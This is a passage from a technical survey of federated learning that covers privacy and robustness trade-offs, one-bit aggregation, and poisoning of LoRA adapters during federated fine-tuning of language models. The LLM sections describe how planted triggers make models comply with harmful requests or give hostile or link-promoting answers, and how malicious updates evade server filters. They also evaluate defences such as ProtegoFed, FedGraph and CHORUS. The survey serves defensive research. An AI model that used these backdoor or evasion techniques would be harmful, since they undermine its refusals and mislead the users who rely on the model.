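| Flipped labels | 83.6% | 60.3% |
| Flipped signs | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| Min-Sum, an optimised attack | 75.7% | 74.7% |

Flipped labels barely affected accuracy when there was little noise but lowered it by more than 15 points when the noise was strong. The theory describes this interaction between privacy and robustness, which is substantial with ordinary aggregation rules.

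A dense projection matrix can take too much memory to be practical. Shestakov and colleagues estimate that one for ResNet-18 would need about 37 TB when compressing by half. Building the projection from smaller matrices reduced this to 70 MB, and applying it took 6.5 milliseconds on a GPU.

### One bit per parameter

PRoBit+, by Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, combines all three goals with personalisation. Each client trains its own model with the same penalty as in Ditto. For every parameter, it sends a single random bit. If the parameter has changed by x, the client sends +1 with probability

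(b + x)/(2b)

and −1 otherwise, where b is at least as large as any client's change. The server averages the bits and multiplies by b.

Suppose b is 0.01 and all clients have x = 0.004. Each client sends +1 with probability 70%. If 70 of 100 clients do so, the average bit is 0.4, and the server recovers the correct value, 0.004. Ordinary sign-based methods would record only that the parameter had increased.

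The adapters in the running example would need 0.52 MB per round, a sixteenth of the normal upload. Over 500 rounds, a client would send 262 MB instead of 4.2 GB.

The squared error from using random bits is (b² − x²)/M for M clients. In the example, the typical error is 0.0009 with 100 clients and 0.00009 with 10,000. The method therefore suits large populations of phones better than small groups of organisations. The convergence bound improves more slowly than the squared error because its privacy term falls only in proportion to 1/√M.

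Attackers cannot gain influence by sending large values, since each client sends only one bit per parameter. If attackers make up a share β of the clients, they can shift the expected result by at most 2βb. With 10% malicious clients and b = 0.01, that is 0.002 for every parameter. This would halve the honest change of 0.004, and it could reverse any change smaller than 0.002. Adding clients does not reduce this limit if the malicious share stays the same.

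The random bits also provide differential privacy, with δ = 0, if b exceeds the largest change by at least

(1 + 1/ε)·Δ₁.

Here Δ₁ is the most that one record can change the update, summed over all parameters. A larger b makes each bit more random, which improves privacy but also increases the error and gives attackers more influence.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. It covers only one round, and the tests used ε = 0.1 for each of 300 rounds. The total ε is therefore 30 by simple addition, or about 11 with more careful accounting and δ = 10⁻⁵. Lan and colleagues also set Δ₁ to 0.0002, but the algorithm does not clip updates to enforce this limit. That value would mean one record changes each of ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on average.

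A larger Δ₁ quickly makes the method impractical. If one record could change each of the 4.19 million adapter parameters by a millionth, Δ₁ would be 4.19, and b would have to be at least 46 for ε = 0.1. Even with a million clients, the typical error would be about 0.05 per parameter, more than ten times the change of 0.004 in the example.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10% of them malicious. Each client had six of the ten classes.

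| Attack | PRoBit+, ε = 0.1 per round | Majority vote on signs | Geometric median, full updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.7% | 10.5% | 63.1% |
| Flipped and enlarged updates | 49.9% | 15.7% | 64.2% |
| Updates that cancel the honest ones | 46.8% | 19.9% | 64.0% |
| Copies of one honest client | 58.1% | 10.7% | 63.9% |

PRoBit+ was far more accurate than voting on signs, which failed to train the network. It was still 6 to 17 points less accurate than the geometric median, which used 32 times as much traffic and gave no privacy guarantee. On Fashion-MNIST, with at most two classes per client, the attack that cancelled honest updates reduced accuracy to 41% for PRoBit+ and 76% for the geometric median.

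The algorithm returns the shared model, and the results seem to be for that model. They do not show how well the personalised models resisted the attacks or whether those models outperformed ones that clients trained alone. Islamov and colleagues also object that the proof requires clients to be more alike than they are in heterogeneous federated learning. It assumes that every client's gradient shrinks when the average gradient does. This assumption fails if clients need different models.

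In the main tests without attackers, clients sent one extra bit per round indicating whether their loss had risen or fallen, and the server adjusted b by majority vote. Lan and colleagues switched this off in the attack tests because malicious clients could have misreported their losses.

### Personalised methods without a privacy guarantee

Two other personalised methods aim for robustness and low communication but not differential privacy. *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses a random projection that stays fixed throughout training. Each client keeps a full model but sends only its projection, and the penalty that ties the client's model to the shared model applies only to this projection. The server therefore never has to reconstruct a full update, and the clients coordinate on only k combinations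 of their parameters.

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) aggregates updates with the Huber function, which grows with the square of the distance for nearby updates but only linearly for distant ones. An extreme update therefore has no more influence than a moderately unusual one, an effect similar to centred clipping. Clients reduce traffic by communicating only at random times and training locally in between, but each message is still full size.

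The table compares the methods' proven guarantees, assumptions and overhead. Upload sizes are for the 4.19 million adapter parameters at 16 bits each, except for PRoBit+.

| Method | What it proves | Main assumptions | Upload per message | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-DSHB with SMEA | Nearly the lowest possible error with record-level privacy | Strongly convex loss, limited gradients | 8.4 MB | Number of subsets explodes as groups grow |
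| ByzULDP | Lowest possible order of error with user-level privacy | Trusted server, strongly convex loss | 8.4 MB | Slower reaction to new gradients |
| CafCor | Error between that of a trusted server and independent noise | Secret seed for every pair, limited gradients | 8.4 MB | About three times Krum's computation in the example |
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Convergence with privacy for non-convex losses | Smooth loss, few extreme gradients | 8.4 MB | Very large error bound for large models |
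| Fed-DPRoC | Record-level privacy, but the robustness proof has an error | Limited gradients, shared random matrix | 0.84 MB at tenfold compression | Possibly more rounds |
| PRoBit+ | Privacy per round and a limit on attackers' influence | Small Δ₁, similar clients | 0.52 MB | Lower accuracy, especially with few clients |
| Fixed random projection | Convergence, no differential privacy | Smooth loss, shared random matrix | Depends on k | Clients coordinate on fewer directions |
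| Huber aggregation | Convergence under attack, no differential privacy | Limited differences between clients | 8.4 MB, but less often | More local training between messages |

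## What changes when clients fine-tune small adapters of a large language model?

Researchers tested most of the poisoning defences described so far on small image classifiers. Clients that fine-tune a large language model together usually send only a low-rank (LoRA) adapter, which changes both the attacks and the defences. The adapter's small size offers little protection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows, outside federated learning, that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a tampered model that leaks clients' data even when the clients fine-tune its transformer blocks with LoRA.

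### Averaging the factors separately

LoRA adds the product BA to a frozen weight matrix. In a common design, the server averages the clients' B matrices, separately averages their A matrices, and sends both averages back. This differs from averaging the clients' changes to the model. The table shows an example with two honest clients, a 2 × 2 weight matrix and rank-1 adapters.

| | B (a column) | A (a row) | Rows of the product BA |
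|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Client 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Average of the two clients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, 0) and (0, ½) |
| Product of the averaged factors | | | (¼, ¼) and (¼, ¼) |

Averaging the clients' changes would alter two entries by a half each. The server's result alters all four entries by a quarter each, including two that neither client changed.

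A malicious client can exploit this mismatch by sending client 1's B with client 2's A. Each factor is a copy of an honest one, so a server that checks the factors separately finds nothing unusual. But their product changes only the top-right entry, which neither honest client changed. After the server averages each factor across all three clients, that entry is the largest in the product of the averages, at 4/9.

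Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, built an attack that exploits this weakness. A malicious client chooses factors that each look like honest ones but whose product pulls the model in a harmful direction, and the small shifts build up over many rounds. In tests with two malicious clients out of ten, a limit on update length caught none of the malicious updates. A method that flags unusual directions also caught none, and it wrongly flagged 14% of honest updates. FoolsGold, which flags clients whose updates are too similar, caught 1.2% of the malicious updates.

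The next table shows how the attack changed the models' answers. Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable, and BLEU measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Openly malicious answers | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4% → 6.6% | 14.9 → 30.4 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.4% → 3.7% | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.1% → 5.1% | 18.0 → 38.0 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
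| ChatGLM-6B | 0.3% → 5.6% | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.76 → 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | 0% → 0.7% | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

The attack was hard to detect but did only moderate damage, except to ChatGLM-6B. LLaMA-13B's BLEU score even rose, although the paper's text reports a fall.

The obvious remedy is to check the product. Dong and colleagues warn that this gives up some of LoRA's efficiency. For a matrix of width 4,096 and a rank-8 adapter, the product has 16.8 million entries, compared with 65,536 in the two factors. However, a server that only needs lengths and distances does not have to write the product out. The inner product of two clients' updates equals

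trace[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)],

where both brackets are only 8 × 8. Computing it takes about eight times as many multiplications as comparing the factors directly, and a thirty-second of what comparing the full products would take. Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing could therefore judge the real updates at a moderate cost, but the coordinate-wise median would need the full matrices.

Averaging the products can also produce an update too large for the adapter, since the average of ten rank-8 updates can have rank 80. If all clients use the same frozen A, averaging the B matrices gives exactly the average of the products, and the result still fits into a rank-8 adapter. However, freezing A leaves the adapter less able to learn, as it does in differentially private training.

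Checking the product does not stop every attack. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious updates that imitate honest ones after multiplication. The attacker observes some honest clients' updates, learns how their values vary together, and generates harmful updates with the same patterns and similar distances and angles. This lowered the shared model's accuracy by up to 26% on two text-classification datasets. Encrypting the adapters would hide honest updates from the attacker, but it would also hide all updates from the server's filters.

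### How much poisoned data is enough?

Language-model training often uses text from outsiders, such as crowd workers or users whose chats a company collects, so an honest client can unknowingly train on poisoned examples. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this with ten clients that trained rank-4 adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions. The poisoned examples paired a trigger with an answer that invited the user to click a malicious link. The trigger was either a meaningless string such as "tq" or the ordinary word "Firstly".

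| Affected clients | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Above 60% |
| All 10 | 2% | 2% | Above 70% |
| All 10 | 10% | 10% | 93–99.5% |

The third column assumes that all clients have the same amount of data. Poison spread thinly over every client worked about as well as twice as much poison concentrated in four clients. This is probably because each additional poisoned example within a client has less effect. Once the client's model has learned the trigger, its loss on those examples is small, and so is their gradient. When only four clients are poisoned, the clean clients also pull the average back.

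Krum kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. FreqFed, which converts updates into frequencies and keeps the largest group of similar ones, did the same. Both failed when most clients had poisoned data, because they rely on the majority sending clean updates.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly the combined update pointed in the backdoor's direction. This alignment rose quickly at the start of training, peaked, and then faded as the model finished learning the trigger. After that, affected clients' updates looked much like clean ones, so a filter that the server switches on late may have nothing to remove.

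### Attacks on refusals

A malicious client can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, without using a trigger. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which lowered the rate of safe responses by as much as 70%. Six established defences recovered at most four percentage points.

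Ye and colleagues argue that these defences fail because honest and malicious clients' training has similar effects on the weights. Honest clients train the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, while malicious clients train it to answer harmful ones the same way. Both make the model more likely to answer instead of refusing, so their updates are hard to tell apart.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals even when the trigger is absent. Four of ten clients trained Llama-2 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Across five types of trigger, the model then complied with 43–57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40–47% of those without it. An ordinary safety test would therefore detect most of this damage.

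Attackers can also do the reverse and make a model refuse harmless requests that contain a trigger. This denies users help on a topic the attacker chooses, and the refusals may look like caution.

### Removing poisoned examples before training

When poison is spread over many honest clients, the clients themselves can look for it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, use the fact that a backdoor links many different questions to a single answer. A network learns such a simple pattern faster than the links between individual questions and answers, and the difference is visible when the clients convert gradients into frequencies. The filter runs once, before training:

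1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, but only for the B matrix in the model's last layer. It converts these gradients into frequencies and groups similar examples.
2. The client sends the server the centre of its largest group.
3. The server groups the clients' centres and sends everyone the centre of the largest group.
4. Each client adds this shared centre to its own examples, groups them again and keeps only the examples that end up in the same group as the centre.

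The last two steps help when most of a client's data are poisoned, which makes its largest group the wrong one. In tests with such clients, the full method found nearly all the poisoned examples, while filtering without the shared centre found only about half.

In the main tests, 25 clients each had 10% poisoned data. Four attacks, tested on four question-answering datasets, succeeded between 21% and 99.9% of the time without a defence, and never with ProtegoFed. ProtegoFed's filter found 92–100% of the poisoned examples. It also reduced attack success to zero on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering took about 13 seconds, or 1% of the training time, and training was then faster because fewer examples remained. When no data were poisoned, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

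The filter fails if most of the data on every client are poisoned. It can also discard many clean examples. In the hardest setting, its scores on one dataset imply that about half of the examples it discarded were clean. This could be a bigger problem in personalised training. Clients compare their examples with a shared centre, so a client with an unusual task might lose good data. The tests did not cover this case, because each one divided a single dataset among the clients and none of them had a very different task.

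Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the filter, in which one trigger led to four different answers. The filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples. However, this attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would handle an evasive attack that works.

A malicious client can skip the filter, so the server still needs its own defence. Combining ProtegoFed with FreqFed stopped the backdoor even when 40% of clients were malicious. The server has to see each client's centre, which is an average gradient in another form and so reveals about as much about the client's data as an ordinary gradient for the same matrix.

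### Looking for clients that agree too much

FedGraph flags updates that are too similar, whereas most filters flag updates that differ from the rest. It does this because malicious clients train towards the same goal, while honest clients have different data. The server links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all other clients. It groups clients by these numbers and discards those outside the majority group.

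In one round, for example, four malicious clients were all linked to one another, while the six honest clients had no links. The honest clients therefore had identical numbers and formed the majority group.

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on three models with about 7 billion parameters. When four of ten clients trained Llama-2 to give hostile answers to a trigger, the attack succeeded 44–92% of the time with plain averaging and never with FedGraph. It caught 95.5% of malicious updates and discarded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME and FreqFed caught fewer than a quarter of the malicious updates and discarded about half of the honest ones.

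FedGraph works less well when fewer attackers send similar updates. It caught a lone attacker only 30–40% of the time, although that attack was weaker and succeeded at most 37% of the time with plain averaging. With three attackers, it caught only 17% of the updates in an attack triggered by the phrase "Current year: 2024". That attack succeeded 34% of the time with FedGraph and 31% without it. Chen and colleagues considered attackers who use fewer clients or less poison to avoid detection, but not attackers who deliberately make their updates less alike.

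In another test, the attackers tried to make the model misclassify the sentiment of film reviews. With FedGraph, their success rate stayed around 40%, but it was about the same without the trigger, so the errors probably reflect a poor classifier more than a surviving backdoor.

Strong differences between clients' data lowered the average detection rate to 85%. Personalised training could also cause honest clients to be mistaken for attackers. For example, if four hospitals have similar patients and six others all differ, the four may look like a group of attackers.

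The tests show little about how FedGraph affects a model's ordinary performance. The reported perplexity is 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so either the training or the measurement went badly wrong.

FedGraph added about 20% to the time per round with 50 clients. This percentage should be lower in practice, because these clients took only two training steps per round. Like other rules that compare every pair of updates, FedGraph suits groups of organisations better than large numbers of phones.

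### Testing how an adapter behaves

A language model can also be tested with prompts, which requires no comparison with a large group of clients. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests in training without a server, where each participant averages its adapter with its neighbours'. Its method, CHORUS, looks for adapters that refuse harmless requests when a trigger appears, and does not need to know the trigger.

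In the first test, each neighbour that received the adapter prompts it with a few example questions and answers, one of which pairs an arbitrary marker word with a refusal. The neighbour then asks a new question containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor is more likely than a clean one to repeat the refusal. After the test, the neighbours vote.

The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The neighbours collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes after the adapter sees it in an example. They compare this with the effect on their own adapters:

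ratio = (increase for the received adapter) / (increase for one's own adapter).

The increases are measured in log-probability per token. The ratio is close to 1 for a phrase that neither adapter has memorised. If the received adapter has already memorised the phrase, the example hardly changes the phrase's probability, so the ratio is close to 0.

The experiments used 16 participants, each with three neighbours, and one attacker. CHORUS reduced the attack's average success rate against the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. In the main setting, one test alone caught 90% of malicious adapters, the other alone caught 92%, and the two together caught all of them. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The extra messages took up 404 bytes per update, compared with about 80 MB for the adapter, but generating the test answers made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times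 as long.

CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest. Both tests also check specifically for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests or recommend a malicious link.

### Repairing the combined model

Ye and colleagues use the server to restore a model's refusal of harmful requests after poisoning. The server prompts a language model, which can be the model under repair, to write harmful and ordinary requests. It then generates safe answers to the harmful requests, aided by a safety reminder, and helpful answers to the ordinary ones. A few training steps on these examples raised the rate of safe responses by up to 69 percentage points, in some cases above the level reached without attackers. The server does not need clients' data or a way to recognise malicious updates. However, the repair only restores behaviour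 that the examples cover, so it would not necessarily remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and limits the signals inside the network. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, start from the observation that triggers often cause unusually large activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. The server sets an upper bound for each activation in selected layers and cuts off anything above it. To choose the bounds z, it minimises

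Σ (output with bounds − output without bounds)² + λ‖z‖

over synthetic examples. The first term preserves the model's normal behaviour, and the second makes the bounds as tight as possible. The server raises λ while accuracy on the synthetic examples holds up and lowers it when accuracy drops too far. It keeps the bounds secret until training ends, so that malicious clients cannot adapt to them.

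This defence also covers cases where the generator of the synthetic data is compromised. If the server trains the shared model on poisoned synthetic data, the backdoor reaches all clients equally, so no update stands out. The bounds can still help because they do not depend on the examples' labels or on differences between clients.

Bi and Li report that the method outperformed existing defences, and it needs fewer than five optimisation steps per round. But they tested it only on ResNet-18 with small photographs. In a language model, a trigger that is common in normal text, such as "Firstly", may not cause unusually large activations.

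The next table compares the defences' best-documented results and costs.

| Defence | Test | Result | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtegoFed | 25 clients, 10% of data poisoned | Success 21–99.9% → 0% | About 13 seconds, once |
| FedGraph | Hostile answers, 4 of 10 clients malicious | Success 44–92% → 0% | About 20% more time per round |
| CHORUS | Triggered refusals, 1 of 16 participants malicious | Success 48–63% → at most 2.2% | 3.0–4.1 times the training time |
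| Safety fine-tuning | Weakened refusals | Up to 69 points more safe responses | A few training steps on the server |
| Activation limits | Image classifiers only | Better than existing defences, according to Bi and Li | Fewer than five steps per round |

### Would a private adapter dilute the attack?

A client could personalise a language model by training a private adapter alongside the shared one. A layer with input x would then compute

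W₀x + B_shared·A_shared·x + B_private·A_private·x.

In small image models, private layers such as FedRep's heads gave some protection against simple backdoors. A private adapter probably protects less, because its output is added to that of the shared adapter, which still responds in full to the trigger. The private adapter could learn to cancel that response, but training on a client's clean data wouldn't lead it to do so if the trigger never appears in them. A trigger that is an ordinary word, such as "Firstly", might be an exception, since clients would also train on normal answers to questions that contain it.

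The model's output layer does not block a backdoor either. It is typically frozen and can already turn an internal representation into a refusal or a link, so a shared adapter only has to produce the right representation. There is no private head that would fail to turn that representation into the attacker's chosen output. Sharing A and keeping B private would be closer to FedRep, because each client would then learn from its own data how to use the shared features. This could still fail against an optimised trigger, as the attacks on FedRep showed.

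No published experiment seems to have tested backdoors on a private adapter that runs beside a shared one. The results for ProtegoFed, FedGraph and the attack on separate factors all concern a single shared adapter. The nearest evidence comes from Biswas and colleagues, whose honest participants each keep their own adapter, train it on clean data and average it with their neighbours' in every round. Without a defence, the backdoor hardly spread for the first twelve rounds, but its success rate on the worst-affected honest participant then rose to 78%. Clean local training therefore did not stop the backdoor from spreading, but these adapters were averaged in full, whereas a private adapter would never be averaged with anyone else's.

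## How well do the tests of these defences match real deployments?

Researchers have tested most of these defences on 10 to 100 clients, often with 10–40% of them malicious, and on small images of digits, clothes or everyday objects. A phone keyboard has millions of users, so an attacker would need hundreds of thousands of phones to control 10% of the clients. A group of hospitals is closer in size to the usual tests, but an attacker would have to compromise an institution that the other members know.

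### How many attackers take part in a round

If a share p of all clients is malicious and the server picks n clients at random, it picks np malicious ones on average. The chance that it picks at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| | Malicious clients per round, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of phones, 50 picked | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% of phones, 1,000 picked | 0.1 | 9.5% |
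| 0.1% of phones, 1,000 picked | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% of phones, 5,000 picked | 5 | 99% |
| 20% of 20 hospitals, all take part | 4 | 100% |

If 0.1% of phones are malicious and 1,000 phones are picked at random for each round, the chance that a given round includes ten or more malicious phones is about one in ten million. A test with 10% malicious clients assumes about 100 in every round.

The unavoidable error of robust aggregation is of order (f/n)·G², or about 0.001·G² for these phones and 0.2·G² for the hospitals. Results from tests with four attackers among 20 clients are therefore relevant to hospitals but greatly overstate the danger to a phone keyboard.

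### The argument that real systems are hard to poison

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument in detail. Two of its four authors worked at Google. The paper estimates that an attacker who only corrupts data could control up to 0.1% of phones. An attacker who rewrites updates has to break into each phone and keep control of it, so the paper's estimate for that attacker is lower, at up to 0.01%.

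A phone for this attack costs an estimated $25. Gboard has around a billion installations, so controlling 0.01% of them would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before paying any engineers. The attack becomes much cheaper if the keyboard trains a separate model for each language. For a language with ten million users, 0.01% is 1,000 phones, or $25,000.

Their experiments used up to 34,000 clients, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them per round. The strongest attack trained the model to make more errors, then scaled the update to just get past the server's rule. At the shares of malicious clients they considered realistic, it lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point against the trimmed mean, MultiKrum or a simple limit on update length. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with the limit on length and did not fall with the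 other two rules. They concluded that the limit, which takes about as much computation as plain averaging, is enough.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging is highly robust, but this is much less convincing. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies the update by as much as 10²⁰, which ruins the model as soon as the server picks one malicious client. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a malicious one once in 200 rounds on average. The study recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that became accurate before the first attack would still get a good score. If the server picked 1,000 clients per round, the first attack would come after about ten rounds on average. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that picking more clients strengthens this attack.

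The paper also reports inconsistent losses for FEMNIST with 0.01% malicious clients, with a drop of ten points in the introduction and about two in the results section.

The study covers only untargeted attacks. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. The study also leaves out personalisation, on the grounds that personalisation cannot help if the shared model is badly corrupted. But Ditto's own tests had shown that clients could still do about as well in that case as by learning alone.

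Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that manipulated updates are unrealistic when the clients are organisations, because contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain their software, and anyone who broke in would risk prosecution. They did not test such updates, but they did test bank customers or hospital patients supplying bad data to 50 organisations, and found no effect even with plain averaging. Contracts probably make attacks rarer, but they do not limit the damage an attack can do. One compromised hospital among 20 makes up 5% of the clients in every round.

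### Later tests with few attackers

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested plain averaging on text from about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 picked per round. An untargeted attack had no effect when fewer than 2% of users were malicious, but it did serious damage at 20%. This supports the earlier argument, though the two papers share two authors.

Some backdoor attacks still work under more realistic conditions. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with 1–10% malicious clients, picked at random from 100. Clients also differed in their data, computing power and connections. Several attacks that had succeeded almost everywhere under ideal conditions became weak or erratic on tables of hospital and shopping records, but several still succeeded most of the time on images and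 text. The server used plain averaging, so these results measure the risk without a defence. The paper is an unfinished draft that leaves out its privacy tests and most of its results for untargeted attacks.

Chen and colleagues understate how likely a sustained attack is. They calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five rounds in a row, but this is the chance for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and has a 13% chance of doing so in each of five consecutive rounds.

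Many attacks require malicious clients to share information, which is another argument for safety, but *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes one that does not. Its malicious clients do not communicate, see anyone else's updates or know the server's defence. The paper reports that the attack got past eight defences on six datasets. An attacker would still have to compromise enough clients, but apparently would not have to coordinate them.

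### What happens when defences face the same tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 30% tested only on MNIST, half used clients with similar data, and 40% used only simple attacks such as flipping labels. Only 24% covered training across many devices, and 4% reported results for individual clients.

The choice of dataset, data split and attack can make a defence look much better than it is. With 20% malicious clients, an attack barely affected the trimmed mean on MNIST but lowered its accuracy by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% when clients' data differed more, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51%. FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based on its past updates, worked perfectly on MNIST but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. It also needs clients to return regularly,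 and phones do not.

The broadest comparison is *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, giving 2,040 combinations. The next table shows averages over both algorithms and both levels of heterogeneity. The targeted attacks are mostly backdoors.

| | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
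|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Geometric median | 60% | 67% | 63% | 52% |
| MultiKrum | 57% | 65% | 33% | 9% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |

No defence was best at everything. FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks but let almost half of the targeted ones succeed on CIFAR-10. MultiKrum stopped most targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but under untargeted attacks on MNIST it was less accurate than plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues found almost no defence that was robust against either kind of attack when clients' data differed. FLTrust was the main exception for untargeted attacks, but the server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' combined data.

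Running times varied even more than the results. On a small digit classifier, Krum, MultiKrum and the medians took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which inspects each model's structure and outputs, took 1.7 million times as long.

These experiments used 20 to 50 clients, all of which took part in every round. This setup resembles a group of organisations more than a population of phones. All the clients used one shared model, so the benchmark does not show whether personalisation would help the clients that a filter excludes.

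### What operators use

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. Robust rules are still uncommon in federated learning software. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms from companies and universities, of which 12 offer differential privacy and seven offer secure aggregation. Only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the open-source project Flower, include a robust rule such as Krum. Operators may leave these options off, however, or add defences of their own.

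In 2023 Google reported that it had deployed more than twenty language models with user-level differential privacy in its keyboard, Gboard, and said that all future neural language models there would need such a guarantee. The published figures correspond to an ε of roughly 4 to 15 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, depending on the model. At the upper end, the guarantee provides very little formal protection. Two of the models also used secure aggregation.

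The clipping that differential privacy requires also limits a malicious phone's influence, but only if the server does the clipping or can check it.

### What a fair test would report

Khan and colleagues recommend testing each defence on realistic data against attacks designed to defeat it, and reporting its overhead and the results for each client. Chen and colleagues add that a backdoor's success can vary widely between rounds, so a single final result can mislead. They average results over the last tenth of training and also report the variation. Personalised defences that claim to protect privacy need to report a few results beyond these.

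| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An attacker who knows the defence, and how many malicious clients join each round | MultiKrum cut BapFL's success to 9%, but it rose to 71% once the attackers adapted |
| Each client's accuracy, with the worst-off shown | If 19 hospitals reach 92% and one reaches 50%, the average is still 90% |
| Accuracy without an attack, and for clients that learn alone | A large gain over one shared model may come from specialising, with no benefit from collaboration |
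| Computation, memory, total traffic and any data the server needs | A defence may be accurate but too slow for the clients it should protect |
| Privacy and robustness in the same run | In the Fed-DPRoC tests, flipped labels cost under one point with little noise but 15 points at ε = 4.5 |

The last row also applies to secure aggregation. If a server filters individual updates in the robustness test but can access only their sum in the privacy test, the results come from two different systems. None of the experiments on personalised defences in the earlier sections reports everything in the table.

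### A phone keyboard

Suppose a phone keyboard app has ten million users and a model with 4.19 million parameters, the same number as in the adapter example. Each upload from a phone is then 8.4 MB. The server picks 1,000 phones per round, and 0.1% of all phones are malicious.

Limiting the length of updates takes little computation, and so does user-level differential privacy if users trust the server to add the noise. The noise is about twice as long as the best possible signal in one round, but it partly cancels over many rounds. Comparing every pair of updates is also possible, at about 2 × 10¹² comparisons per round. However, adversarial training with ten steps needs eleven times the usual computation, which is too much for most phones. Proving the length of a hidden update with Armadillo would take each phone more than an hour.

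The operator therefore has to choose between enforcing the limit and hiding individual updates, unless it can find an independent partner to run a second server. If it enforces the limit, a patient attacker can still have an effect. Let the limit be C and the noise multiplier σ be 1. One malicious phone can move the average by C/1,000 in a round. In any one direction, the noise typically moves it by the same amount, but at random. Over 500 rounds, about 500 malicious updates could add up to a push of

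500 × C/1,000 = 0.5C,

while the noise in that direction would typically add up to only √500 × C/1,000 ≈ 0.02C. Honest updates may push back, but the noise alone would not hide a persistent attack. With 0.01% malicious phones, the push would be 0.05C, still about twice the noise.

An untargeted attack of this size probably does little harm, given the results for limits on update length. A backdoor is more worrying, because an optimised trigger can need only small changes to the model that honest training does not counteract. Personalisation offers limited protection. In 500 rounds, the server picks at most 500,000 of the ten million phones, so at least 95% never take part in training. These phones would have to fit the private part of their model to the finished shared model, and resetting the head did not stop the best triggers. The operator could fine-tune the model on clean text from employees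 or volunteers, but this would work less well for users whose language differs from theirs.

### Twenty hospitals

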